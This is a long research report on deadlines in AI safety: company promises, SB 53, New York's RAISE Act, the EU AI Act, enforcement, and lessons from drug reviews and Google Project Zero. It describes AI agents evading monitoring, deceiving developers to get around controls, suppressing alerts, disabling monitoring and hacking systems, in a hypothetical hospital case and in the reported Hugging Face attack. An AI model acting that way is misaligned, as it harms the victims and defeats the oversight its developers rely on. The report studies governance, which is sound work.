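METR's comparisons suggest that the extra time led to some improvements. In December 2025 METR listed xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment and among those with mechanisms for accountability. It had listed xAI in neither group in March. But METR no longer listed xAI among the companies whose frameworks set out when and how often to run tests. If METR applied the same standard both times, xAI's final framework had a weaker timetable for testing than the draft.

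### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to fictional characters. On October 29, 2025, after several families had sued it over harm to their children, the company promised that by November 25 it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Until then, it would limit these conversations to two hours a day at first and gradually lower the limit.

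TechCrunch reported on November 25 that minors had lost access. Character.AI offered them interactive stories instead. The company kept its promise, at least for users it knew to be minors. How well the ban protects children depends on how many the company can identify, which the promise did not cover.

### The dates side by side

Journalists and watchdog groups write more about missed deadlines than met ones, and a company that delivers on time may get no coverage. The table below lists well-documented cases, so the share of misses in it does not measure how often AI companies miss deadlines overall.

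| Promise | Due | Delivered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of the first 16 Seoul signatories: safety framework | February 2025 summit | By the summit | Kept |
| Mistral and Z.ai: safety framework | February 2025 summit | Not by June 3, 2026 | Missed by almost 16 months or more |
| xAI: final safety framework | May 10, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 102 days late |
| OpenAI: 20 percent of its 2023 computing power for superalignment | July 2027 | Team dissolved in May 2024 | Not yet due, and impossible to check |
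| OpenAI: Media Manager | By 2025 | Not by January 1, 2025 | Missed |
| OpenAI: update on its 90-day safety review | No date for the public part | September 16, 2024 | Kept, 21 days after the review period |
| Google: model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | General availability (June 17, 2025) | April 16, 2025 | Kept by Google's rule, but 22 days after release |
| OpenAI: parental controls | Early October 2025 | September 29, 2025 | Kept |
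| OpenAI: other improvements in the 120-day plan | December 31, 2025 | Some by then | Too vague to judge |
| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for minors | November 25, 2025 | November 25, 2025 | Kept |
| OpenAI: fuller age-gating | December 2025 | January 20, 2026 | About three weeks late |
| Anthropic: log of changes to system prompts | At each change | Entries for 13 models by June 2026 | Apparently kept |
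| xAI: regular updates to published system prompts | No date | None from January to June 3, 2026 | Unclear |
| Meta: model spec | No date | Not by June 3, 2026 | Unfulfilled, but not late |

### What the kept promises have in common

The promises most clearly kept on time had short deadlines and publicly visible results. OpenAI's parental controls and Character.AI's ban each came 27 days after the announcement. Both companies had probably done much of the work before they named a date, which makes a promise easier to keep but means the deadline may have had little effect.

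Both companies were also under legal pressure. Families had sued them, and in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded information from both about how their chatbots affect children. The Seoul signatories faced milder pressure, since governments and journalists would be paying attention during the summit. That pressure mostly went away after the summit, which may be why no further companies published a framework in the following months.

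The promises that companies failed to keep on time tended to require more resources. Media Manager required new technology, and the superalignment team needed chips that OpenAI could also use to build and run products. But that can't explain xAI's delay, because xAI only had to write a framework and already had a draft.

There are too few cases to separate the effects of a short deadline, a small sacrifice and outside pressure, which often occurred together. None of the kept promises in the table required a company to hold back a frontier model or give up a large share of its computing power. Character.AI probably made the largest sacrifice, but by its own account minors were less than 10 percent of its users.

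## How do laws set dates for AI safety, and have the dates held?

A law can require what companies otherwise only promise, and it can penalize missed dates. California, New York and the European Union have set detailed timetables for frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also counts Illinois among the US states with a frontier AI law, and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The California, New York and EU timetables mostly follow that approach. A company doesn't need official approval to release a model, but it has to publish or report certain information by the time of the release, or soon after an incident.

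### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

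| What starts the clock | What the company must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report | None, since the report is due by the release |
| A material change to its safety framework | Publish the new text and a justification | 30 days |
| Discovery of a critical safety incident | Report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
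| Discovery that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| The passage of time | Send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses |
| The passage of time | Review the framework | At least once a year |

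Only large developers have the duties concerning frameworks and internal use. They must also summarize their risk assessments in the transparency report, which can be part of a system card.

If SB 53's release deadline had applied in 2025, Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's for Grok 4 would both have been late, provided the models used enough computing power to be covered. Google's explanation that its release was experimental would probably not have helped, because under SB 53 a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. The only exception is for third parties whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

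However, a company's own use of a model does not count as deployment. For example, SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to publish the system card for Claude Mythos Preview earlier, even though its staff were already using the model. The summaries of internal risk are meant to cover such periods, but they are confidential, and a company that releases a model every ten weeks could start and finish testing a model internally between two summaries.

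Some deadlines run from events that are hard to date. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 doesn't define the "material modification" that starts the 30-day deadline for a framework. The lawyers Gray and Noveroske advise companies to work out for themselves what it means to "discover" an incident. A company might say that it discovered an incident when an engineer noticed something odd in a log, or two weeks later when its lawyers agreed on what had happened. A company that monitors its models badly also discovers incidents later, which delays its deadline.

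SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have given companies 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

SB 53 also makes a large developer's published framework binding, though the company can change it. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company that breaks its own framework, misses a report or publishes an inadequate document can owe up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single violation costs less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

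The company still decides what goes into its framework. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document to comply with the law, which leaves at least part of their better-known safety policies outside the law's requirements. A company can also change its framework up to 30 days before publishing the new text, so outsiders might be reading rules that no longer apply.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". This is sensible because SB 53 relies on a fixed compute threshold. But the legislature would still have to pass any change the department recommends.

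### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

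The amended act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The main difference in timing is that a company must report a safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident occurred, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). California's 15 days arguably start earlier, at discovery, since a company may suspect an incident for days before it concludes that one occurred. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

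Reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the act and can write further rules. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office can also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of New York's. The 72-hour deadline may therefore not last if the federal government sets a longer one.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The strictest ones cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes any model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice can be due months before the release.

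The act requires only that companies report incidents "without undue delay". The exact deadlines are in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document that companies can sign to show how they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

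Under the code, the worse the incident, the sooner the first report is due:

| Type of serious incident | First report due after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

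The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company has twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, which is odd, although a breach may still be spreading when the company reports it.

When a signatory releases a model, it must send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards. The company can take up to 15 more business days if it acts in good faith and sends an interim report. It must update the report at least every six months while the model remains among its most capable. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to reduce the risks, so the public sees far less than the AI Office does.

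### An example: a release on March 1, 2027

Suppose a large developer has signed the code and releases a new frontier model in California, New York and the EU on March 1, 2027. On March 10, its staff discover that AI agents running on the model evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the computers of a French hospital. The hospital had to delay an operation, and the delay seriously injured the patient. The company has already stopped the agents, so nobody is in immediate danger.

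| Deadline | Law | What is due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | California and New York | Transparency report, including summaries of the risk assessments | The public |
| March 1 | EU code | Model Report, or an interim version | AI Office |
| March 13 | New York | Incident report | Department of Financial Services |
| March 15 | EU code | First report on the cybersecurity breach | AI Office |
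| March 22 | EU code | Full Model Report, if the company sent an interim one | AI Office |
| March 25 | California | Incident report | Office of Emergency Services |
| March 25 | EU code | First report on the patient's injury | AI Office |
| April 12 | EU code | Update, if the company sent its first report on March 15 and has not resolved the incident | AI Office |
| June 1 | California | Next summary of internal risks, if the company sent the last one on March 1 | Office of Emergency Services |
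| September 1 | EU code | Updated Model Report, if the model is still among the company's most capable | AI Office |

All these provisions will be in force by then unless lawmakers change them first, though New York's will have been in force for only two months. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws. An executive order can't overturn a state law, but Congress or the courts could. In Europe, the hospital may use AI systems that the act classes as high-risk, but the rules for those systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

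The facts of the incident matter a great deal. If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's services, the AI Office would have to hear by March 12. If the agents had simply stolen some files, the company might not owe California a report at all. SB 53 recognizes only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or injury.
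- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- The company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

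In the example, the patient's injury makes it a clear case.

If the company releases a model every ten weeks, its next one would come out around May 10, well after its first incident reports. These deadlines are therefore short enough to keep up with model releases, unlike most outside reviews. Any remaining delay comes before the company notices the incident or after the authorities receive the report.

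### How the EU has kept its own dates

Governments have had more trouble meeting their own deadlines. The AI Act set dates for officials and standards bodies as well as companies, and several of those dates have slipped. Most dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

| EU deadline | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
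| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2, 2025 | Published on July 10, 2025, 69 days late |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Applied on time |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | Missed, extended to August 2025 and missed again |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Available on time |
| At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) in each member state | August 2, 2026 | Moved to August 2, 2027 |
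| Duties for high-risk systems in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | Moved to December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | Moved to August 2, 2028 |

The code was late after a drafting process with about a thousand participants. Companies had 23 days to study the final text before their duties began, instead of the three months the act intended. The delay probably did little harm, because the Commission kept the start date and could not fine anyone under these rules for another year.

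The late standards mattered much more, because a company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the act. Without the standards, it has to interpret general requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and hope that regulators agree. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards in less than two years, although an international standard typically takes about three. The first one, on how AI providers manage quality, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still unfinished. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by then. It points companies to the code instead, but signing the code doesn't bring the same presumption.

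In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The result is now law as Regulation 2026/1744. The Parliament's research service dates its adoption to May 29, 2026, while *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) puts the Parliament's vote in June. Either way, lawmakers revised the August deadline before it arrived, whereas the standards bodies missed theirs.

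The Omnibus also simplified the rules for smaller organizations and banned harmful uses such as intimate deepfakes made without consent, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains. The new bans applied from December 2, 2026. The package delayed the EU's rules on how people use AI, but it did not change when the duties for general-purpose models began, so the main dates for frontier models stayed the same.

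### The case for and against postponing

The best argument for postponing is that companies could not yet know what compliance required. A small firm that sells software for screening job applicants might have spent a lot of money following its own interpretation of the act, then had to redo the work when the standards came out. Many member states had also been late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. As a result, enforcement would probably have been uneven, and some firms might have withdrawn useful products to be safe.

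Supporters also argued that the delay would protect Europe's competitiveness. This is a weaker reason for a delay, because if the duties cost more than they are worth, they will still do so in December 2027. In that case, lawmakers should change the duties rather than delay them.

Raposo similarly calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels only gave itself more time. She also thinks the act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. People who want strict rules can still accept her criticism of the changes, because they also gain nothing from a pause in which nobody fixes the underlying problem.

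The delay also means that, for another 16 months, people whom an AI system rejects for a job or a loan will lack the protections the act promised them, although existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. It rewards companies that bet on a postponement over those that prepared on time, so more companies may put off preparing next time.

Under the Commission's first version of the delay, the duties would have started when the standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. This would have matched the timing of the rules to what companies needed, but it would have given standards bodies some control over when the law applied, and many of the experts on their committees work for companies that would have to comply. The final law has fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, but the standards could be late again and companies could ask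 for another extension on the same grounds.

The act already had a partial solution for late standards, which was to let the Commission write "common specifications" itself. A company that follows these gets the same presumption of compliance as one that follows the standards. A shorter postponement with a firm date for the specifications would have dealt with the main reason for the delay, though the Commission would have needed enough technical staff to write them.

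Colorado postponed its law in a less orderly way. In May 2024 it passed an act that requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. The governor, Jared Polis, signed it with reservations and asked lawmakers to improve it before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. They couldn't agree on changes, so in a special session in August 2025 they only moved the date, to June 30, 2026.

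The 21 months between the signing of Colorado's act and its original start date were supposed to be for fixing it, but most of the serious bargaining took place close to the deadline. The governor who signed the act also doubted its basic design, a problem the EU's act did not have. The distant start date let lawmakers pass the act without settling their disagreement, which then came back as an argument about the date.

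### Deadlines for US agencies

American presidents and Congress have also set AI deadlines for federal agencies. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho checked whether agencies had done what the early ones required in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). They divided two executive orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into 45 requirements and searched for public evidence that the responsible agency had carried out each one. They could verify fewer than 40 percent.

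They also checked whether up to 220 agencies had published a required inventory of their AI uses. Nearly half had not, including some that clearly used machine learning. The method may undercount compliance, because an agency can do the work without publishing anything. That limitation doesn't apply to the inventories, which agencies were required to publish.

The AI in Government Act gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, 270 days to issue guidance on how agencies should use AI. The deadline was in September 2021. OMB issued the guidance on March 28, 2024, two and a half years late.

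By then OMB had a second deadline for the same work. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI, signed on October 30, 2023, gave OMB 150 days, until March 28, 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology also used all the time it was allowed, finishing a guide to the risks of generative AI on July 26, 2024, 270 days after the order.

Lawrence, Ho and other researchers at Stanford also tracked the 2023 order, counting 150 requirements and recording which agency was responsible for each and when it was due. After the first 90 days, they found that the White House had released too little detail for outsiders to confirm some of the work it listed as complete. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 13 requirements on management and staffing and found in September 2024 that agencies had fully implemented all of them.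 In October 2024, the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due in the first year, more than 100 in all, on schedule.

The 40 percent and 100 percent figures don't show that agencies improved, because the lower one counts only what outsiders could verify and the higher one is the government's own report on itself. The auditors' sample of 13 is the most reliable evidence for the 2023 order, but it is small and concerns internal administration more than the safety of AI models. Still, OMB, which had missed a deadline from Congress by years, met one from the president to the day. The date itself may not have been the main reason OMB met the second deadline, since the White House was following the 2023 deadlines closely and had made AI a priority after ChatGPT came out.

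The results of an executive order may not last even if agencies meet its deadlines. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The revocation removed the basis for a planned reporting requirement for AI developers. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed that companies training very large models report to it every quarter on their activities and safety tests, but it had not finished the rule when the order was revoked. Passing a statute takes longer than issuing an executive order, but a president can't revoke a statute alone.

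### Enforcement up to December 2026

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misaligned behavior that the framework required for a model with High hacking capability. OpenAI replied that it had complied, since those protections were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. A law that makes a framework binding doesn't clarify what an ambiguous framework requires.

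The Midas Project could not sue OpenAI under SB 53 because only California's attorney general can sue for the law's penalties. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, but on a different legal basis.

The suit concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena and the office's wider monitoring of whether AI companies comply with California law. Bonta's office sued on November 16.

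The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws and not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and endangered the public by testing dangerous models in a flawed environment.

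OpenAI denies that it neglected safety. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that a company spokesperson said the suit seems to single OpenAI out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

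SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident is one likely reason for the state to use the older laws instead. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which is far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The attack might still count if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, but the state would have to show that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and that it revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents were in a test of hacking ability at the time, so lawyers could argue for years about whether that test was designed to provoke the deception. In October, OpenAI reported finding that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which looks closer to what the definition describes.

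The remedies also differ. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. Under the older laws, the state is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay back any money it obtained improperly. Fines under those laws are only $2,500 per violation per defendant, so the state would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach the $1 million that a single violation of SB 53 can cost. That is possible because courts can count each misleading statement to the public separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in a case about misleading marketing, mostly because there were so many separate communications.

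According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If most of those 80 incidents fell outside SB 53's definition, the law did not require OpenAI to report them within 15 days, or at all. With a wider definition that included serious near misses, the state would have received this information without a subpoena, but it would also have had to sort through many trivial reports.

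The complaint adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The 15 days allowed by SB 53 would have started only then. OpenAI announced the attack publicly on July 21, so the deadline, if it applied, made little difference to how soon people found out.

The state sued 17 weeks after that announcement, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 the next day. That was quick for a major state lawsuit, but OpenAI had released GPT-6 in the meantime, and a judgment could take years. The state can ask for an order that covers future models, which would matter more than a penalty for experiments OpenAI finished long ago.

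Other plaintiffs have relied on general laws too. Boone reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbots by the time California sued. Florida's Attorney General's Office, for example, is suing under the state's deceptive business practices law and public nuisance law. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't fully understand. The Unfair Competition Law allows private parties to sue if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, so the groups may have to show such a loss before a court considers the rest of their case.

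## Do deadlines improve safety work or rush it?

A deadline can bring staff and money to safety work that would otherwise be put off until after product launches. It can also make people finish before the work is good enough. AI companies have published little evidence about either effect, but researchers have measured both in drug regulation and software security.

### Anthropic's late evaluation

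In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late and used the extra time to improve its elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. If testers do this badly, a dangerous model can look harmless. Anthropic then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

This may have been a sensible correction. A test that misses a dangerous capability is worse than one that arrives three days late, since the company may rely on the wrong result until the next round. Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or giving it many attempts and keeping the best one. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

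But Anthropic also gave itself three more months when the testers had needed only three more days. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows 1.7-fold in three months and threefold in six, so each test result has to remain valid through much more progress. Extra time also doesn't guarantee better elicitation. A team can leave out a basic technique as easily in six months as in three, and a checklist would address that more directly. Anthropic did start to track such gaps systematically.

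Anthropic was probably right about the problem, but it made a bigger change than it needed to. It could have kept the three-month interval, allowed a two-week grace period, and publicly explained each use of it.

### The forcing-function argument

Anthropic hopes its public Roadmap will act as a "forcing function" by making it easier for people in different departments to work together on safety. This is plausible, because a team that needs help from another department can point to a date the company has announced.

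The only past success the Roadmap cites is Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which guard against the theft of its models and their use for chemical or biological weapons. The old policy required these safeguards before launch, so the example is better evidence for launch conditions than for dated goals. It also relies on Anthropic's own judgment of why the work got done.

Four of the Roadmap's first eight goals are complete so far, and one has been retired. These results can't show whether deadlines improve safety work or rush it, because nobody outside Anthropic knows when it would have finished the same work without a deadline. Anthropic could help answer this by publishing how many people worked on each goal before and after it announced the deadline.

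### Deadlines for drug reviews

In the two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limits for reviewing new drugs, and critics complained that it was too slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency collect fees from drug companies. In return, the FDA agreed to finish about nine in ten reviews within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for most others. After 1997, the 12-month deadline dropped to 10 months. If the agency missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

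By 2008, fees under the arrangement covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, investigated whether the deadlines also made the FDA rush. It compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14 percent later left the market for safety reasons or received a new boxed warning, the most serious kind of warning on a drug's label, compared with 3 percent of the others.

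The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Agency official Douglas Throckmorton also said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The researchers put only 88 of 314 drugs in that group, so the two sides probably classified many drugs differently.

Carpenter admitted that his team had left out "four or five" boxed warnings, but said many were also missing from the FDA's records. The corrected rates were 15 percent for the 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent for the other 226. The ratio between the two rates fell from almost five to three, while the gap in percentage points barely changed. These rates represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few mistakes could change the comparison considerably.

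A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals since 1950. For priority drugs under the new deadlines, the approval rate among drugs still under review was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the deadlines, the rate was lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. This is strong evidence that the deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions.

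The evidence that deadlines made those decisions worse is more mixed. Schick, Miller and colleagues used the FDA's internal database to look for early signs of later safety problems (*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, 2017). They were FDA officials (Mezher, *FDA Officials*, 2017), and one of them, Clark Nardinelli, had written a reply to the 2008 study. Downing, Shah and colleagues studied a similar period but also counted the FDA's safety communications as safety events (*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, 2017).

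| Study | Drugs | Result for approvals close to a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337, approved 1993–2007 | Odds of a new boxed warning 3.27 times as high, and of a safety withdrawal 6.92 times as high |
| Schick and colleagues | 219, submitted from November 1997 and on sale before the end of 2009 | No association with boxed warnings or withdrawals |
| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | 1.90 times the rate of safety events (95 percent confidence interval, 1.19 to 3.05) |

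Safety withdrawals are rare, so the 6.92 figure is especially uncertain. Schick and colleagues had only 11 withdrawals and 30 boxed warnings, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

The pattern could also arise because some drugs are harder to review. If a drug has worrying trial results, reviewers may need all the available time, and the drug may cause more harm later however carefully they work. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but could not adjust for everything reviewers knew. Downing and colleagues found that drugs with reviews shorter than 200 days had less than half as many safety events as other drugs. Easy cases may finish first, so a fast review is not necessarily careless.

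*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined when regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approved drugs. In the sample, 18.64 percent of approvals came in December, more than double the average for the other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays. No law required this timing, and the December drugs did not appear to be more complex than other drugs. Yet drugs approved before these informal deadlines had more reported adverse effects, including deaths. The effect was larger for drugs approved in especially busy Decembers, when regulators had the most reason to hurry.

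Cohen and colleagues could not tell whether the rushing did more harm than good, because they could not measure how much patients gained from the drugs. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This doesn't contradict the 2011 finding, since reviewers may have rushed some decisions just before the deadline while the extra money improved reviews in general.

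It is less certain how rushing would cause harm. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about having too little time to consult outside advisers and about finishing drug labels in a hurry. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs under the deadline system were less likely to go before an advisory committee. Even a drug that deserves approval can cause avoidable harm if its label gives the wrong dose or omits a dangerous interaction.

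### Google's 90-day rule for software flaws

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for security flaws in software, including other companies' products. When it finds one, it privately tells the company responsible, which then has 90 days to release a fix. If the company misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the technical details anyway.

Before Google's Project Zero team existed, its researchers had let companies choose the timing for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). Under the team's 90-day deadline, one company responded 40 percent faster over a seven-year period, and another doubled how often it released security updates. There was no comparison group, so companies may have become better at fixing flaws for other reasons. Still, the improvement is large and is what a deadline would encourage.

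In February 2015, Project Zero added a grace period of up to 14 days to its deadline for companies that commit to a fix within that time, because one company had planned its monthly update for two days after the deadline. Companies had fixed 154 flaws by then, 85 percent of them within 90 days (Google, 2015). The table shows what happened afterwards. The last two rows are counts from the team's public logs, *Reporting Transparency 2025* and *Reporting Transparency*. The final row covers only flaws whose 90 days had ended by November 3, 2026.

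| Flaws | Total | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed in the grace period | Fixed later or still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 1,629 (85%) | 238 (12%) | 60 (3%) |
| Reported June to December 2025 | 38 | 24 (63%) | 9 (24%) | 5 (13%) |
| Reported January to early August 2026 | 46 | 37 (80%) | 3 (7%) | 6 (13%) |

Project Zero's headline figure for the first row, 96.9 percent "fixed under deadline", includes fixes made during the grace period but excludes flaws that companies refused to fix. Those made up 3.7 percent of the 376 flaws reported from 2019 to 2021 (Schoen 2022). The recent results are worse, though the numbers are small. Nine of the 11 slowest cases in the last two rows were in Google's own products. This suggests that the team doesn't hide its employer's failures, and that publicity doesn't always get a fix out on time.

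Google Project Zero extended its deadlines in only ten of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that got 216 days. Its *90+30 policy* sets a seven-day deadline, with a three-day grace period, for flaws that attackers are already using.

The deadline also led to some of the problems that critics of deadlines would expect, including fixes that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw. In 2020, Project Zero made thorough fixes one of its official goals and began waiting until day 90 to publish a flaw's details, which normally applied even if the company fixed the flaw on day 20 (Willis, 2020). If the fix turned out to be incomplete, the team would add the new details to the existing report without setting a new deadline, so a company couldn't gain time by releasing a poor fix.

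In 2021 the team changed the timing again. If a fix meets the deadline, the team now waits 30 days after the fix to publish details, which gives users time to install it. Since July 2025 it has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that it has made the report and when the deadline expires. Willis (2025) wrote that this should help when one company's product contains another company's component, because users aren't safe until the product's maker passes on the fix.

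Deadlines can also pull staff away from other safety work. Google Project Zero says that some companies put its reports ahead of reports from researchers who set no deadline. An AI company could likewise move staff from a safety project with no deadline to a public goal with one, even if the first project mattered more.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Project Zero's rule works well partly because everyone can tell when a fix is finished. Engineers had also fixed many similar flaws, so the team could choose an ambitious but realistic deadline. Most importantly, Project Zero can enforce the deadline itself, because it doesn't need the company's permission to publish the flaw.

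Some AI safety work has the first two features. A company can block a particular jailbreak, fix a security flaw in the systems that store its models, or publish a required report, and outsiders can check at least some of the results. Short deadlines with a small grace period make sense for these tasks.

Google Project Zero's penalty for missing a deadline, publishing the details of the unfixed flaw, is harder to copy for AI. Outside evaluators often depend on an AI company for access, and some have to let it redact their findings. Publishing the details may also be more dangerous. Project Zero argues that its reports rarely help attackers much, because turning one flaw into a practical attack usually takes a lot more work. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon might take no further work to use. Evaluators could instead announce that they had found a serious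 problem and when the company should fix it, without revealing the method. They would then need a different penalty for missing the deadline, such as a delay to the next launch.

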